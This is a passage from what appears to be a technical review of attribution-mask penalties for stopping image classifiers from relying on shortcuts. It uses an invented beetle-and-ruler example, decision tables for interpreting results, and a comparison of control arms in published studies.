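Prediction overlap, or how often two networks are both right or both wrong, can reveal differences that are lost in averages. The most useful baseline is the overlap between two runs of the same arm. If a network trained with true masks and one trained with random masks overlap just as much, using true rather than random masks probably made no difference to what the networks learned.

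### From results to conclusions

| Pattern of results | Most likely conclusion |
|---|---|
| True masks beat no penalty but not the uniform penalty or random masks | Regularisation alone |
| True masks beat every control, and only the response to the shortcut falls | The content of the masks led to better features |
| True masks beat random masks but not shuffled ones | The usual position of the masks matters, and marking each image adds little |
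| True masks beat the controls, but training on masked images does as well | The masks help, and penalising attributions is unnecessary |
| Responses to the shortcut and the intended feature fall equally | The penalty weakened the network's response to everything |
| Attribution to the shortcut falls, but editing it has the same effect as before | The network met the penalty without reducing its reliance |
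| The response to the shortcut falls, but shifted accuracy does not rise | The network found another shortcut or could not learn the intended feature |
| Shifted accuracy rises, but the response to the shortcut does not fall | The gain came from something other than this shortcut |
| The gain appears only after tuning on shifted data | The result depends on information that designers may not have |

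Real results will often match several rows. In an invented example, a network must tell two species of beetle apart. In the training photographs, a ruler lies beside every beetle of one species and none of the other. In the shifted test, half of the beetles of each species have a ruler. The last two columns give the share of test photographs for which the network's answer changes when an editor adds or removes the ruler, or swaps the beetle for one of the other species. All figures are percentages, averaged over 20 runs.

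| Arm | Unshifted accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Ruler edited | Beetle edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 97 | 66 | 62 | 32 |
| Tuned weight decay | 96 | 70 | 52 | 40 |
| Uniform penalty | 95 | 72 | 46 | 44 |
| Random masks | 95 | 71 | 48 | 42 |
| Shuffled masks | 95 | 76 | 38 | 52 |
| Inverted masks | 95 | 62 | 66 | 24 |
| True masks | 94 | 84 | 20 | 68 |
| Training on masked images | 94 | 85 | 18 | 70 |
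| Training without the shortcut | 93 | 90 | 6 | 80 |

The network classifies exactly one of the two photographs correctly if replacing the beetle does not change its answer, and both if the answer changes in the right direction. Shifted accuracy should therefore be about 50% plus half the value in the last column, as it is here.

The true masks gain 18 points over no penalty, which closes three quarters of the gap to the ceiling. The uniform penalty gains 6, so smoothing could account for a third of the improvement. Shuffled masks gain 10, which suggests that information about where rulers usually lie adds another 4. The remaining 8 points require masks that match their images. This division is approximate because the effects may not be additive.

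If the paired differences between true masks and the uniform penalty have a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% interval for their 12-point gap is about 9.7 to 14.3. The content of the masks clearly matters. The network also responds less to the ruler and more to the beetle, so it has learned better features. It still relies on the ruler more than a network trained without the shortcut does.

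The example gives no reason to prefer attributions to a simpler method. Training on masked images is 1 point better than the attribution penalty, and with the same standard deviation the interval runs from 1.3 points worse to 3.3 points better. Suppose also that the ruler's share of the penalised input gradients fell from 45% to 1%, but its share of an occlusion map fell only from 41% to 14%. The edits support the smaller drop shown in the occlusion map.

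Now suppose the researchers choose λ without shifted data, and the true masks reach 78% and the uniform penalty 67%. The uniform penalty's gain falls from 6 points to 1, so most of it depended on tuning with shifted images. The true masks still lead by 11 points, so the conclusion about their content still holds. But designers who lack shifted data should expect a gain of 12 points from the true masks instead of 18.

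### What published studies have included

| Study | Arms besides the proposed method | Measurements besides shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shrestha and colleagues | No penalty; inverted, fixed random and changing random cues; a regulariser without cues | Training and unshifted accuracy; prediction overlap; attributions |
| Viviano and colleagues | No penalty; training on masked images; training without the shortcut | Three kinds of attribution map |
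| Friedrich and colleagues | No penalty; corrected copies; training without decoys; half masks | Training accuracy; attribution methods not used in training |
| Heo and colleagues | No penalty; altered masked features; a method that uses group labels | Worst-group accuracy; edited patches and backgrounds; relative core sensitivity |
| Ghitu and colleagues | No penalty; misplaced, enlarged, shrunken and missing masks; different amounts of weight decay | Worst-group accuracy; stability of gradients |
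| Nagano and colleagues | No penalty; random masks and a uniform penalty, for drawing boxes only | Overlap of boxes |
| Knights | Original network; shuffled maps | Unshifted accuracy; agreement with human gaze |
| Rajput | No penalty; uniform penalty; wrong directions | Sensitivity to the shift |
| Hong and colleagues | No guidance; segmentation and greyscale targets | Unshifted accuracy and AUC |
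| Talies and colleagues | No guidance; two misleading targets | Match between attributions and targets |

No study in the table ran all eight arms. Shrestha and colleagues, Knights and Rajput ran the strongest controls, but on tasks without a shortcut that a mask could cover. Heo and colleagues' edits come closest to measuring reliance, but their comparison has no random or shuffled masks. The most direct test of regularisation alone would combine these edits with Shrestha and colleagues' controls, on a task with a shortcut that a mask can cover.

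Ghitu and colleagues ran something close to a random-mask control by placing some masks far from the shortcut. This lowered their method's accuracy, especially where the masks were large, so its gain depended on what the masks covered.

### Unnamed shortcuts and wrong masks

The protocol can test only the shortcuts that researchers have thought of. If the photographs of one beetle species also came from a different camera, the network could stop using the ruler and use the camera's colours instead. Editing the ruler would then have no effect, and accuracy would be high on a shifted test set from the same cameras. Rajput proves for a linear model that insensitivity to any finite set of tested changes does not guarantee insensitivity to the changes that occur in use. Ghitu and colleagues warn that suppressing one of several shortcuts can make a network rely more on the others. Photographs from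 a new source can expose such a failure but cannot identify its cause.

The whole protocol can also fail to detect errors in the masks. If the masks cover the ruler but not its shadow, the network can use the shadow. An editor who removes only the masked pixels will leave the shadow in place and wrongly conclude that the network no longer responds to the ruler. Training on masked images has the same problem because the shadow remains in them. Changes that do not depend on the masks, such as photographing the same beetle again without a ruler, would reveal the error.

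A mask that covers part of the beetle causes a different problem because it also penalises the intended feature. The true masks may then do no better than the uniform penalty, and the decision table would wrongly point to regularisation alone. A large gap between the penalised model and the model trained without the shortcut is a warning sign, but a weak penalty can produce the same gap. Shrestha and colleagues recommend synthetic datasets in which the relevant region is known for every example. These remove most doubt about the masks, but somebody still chose which shortcuts to plant.
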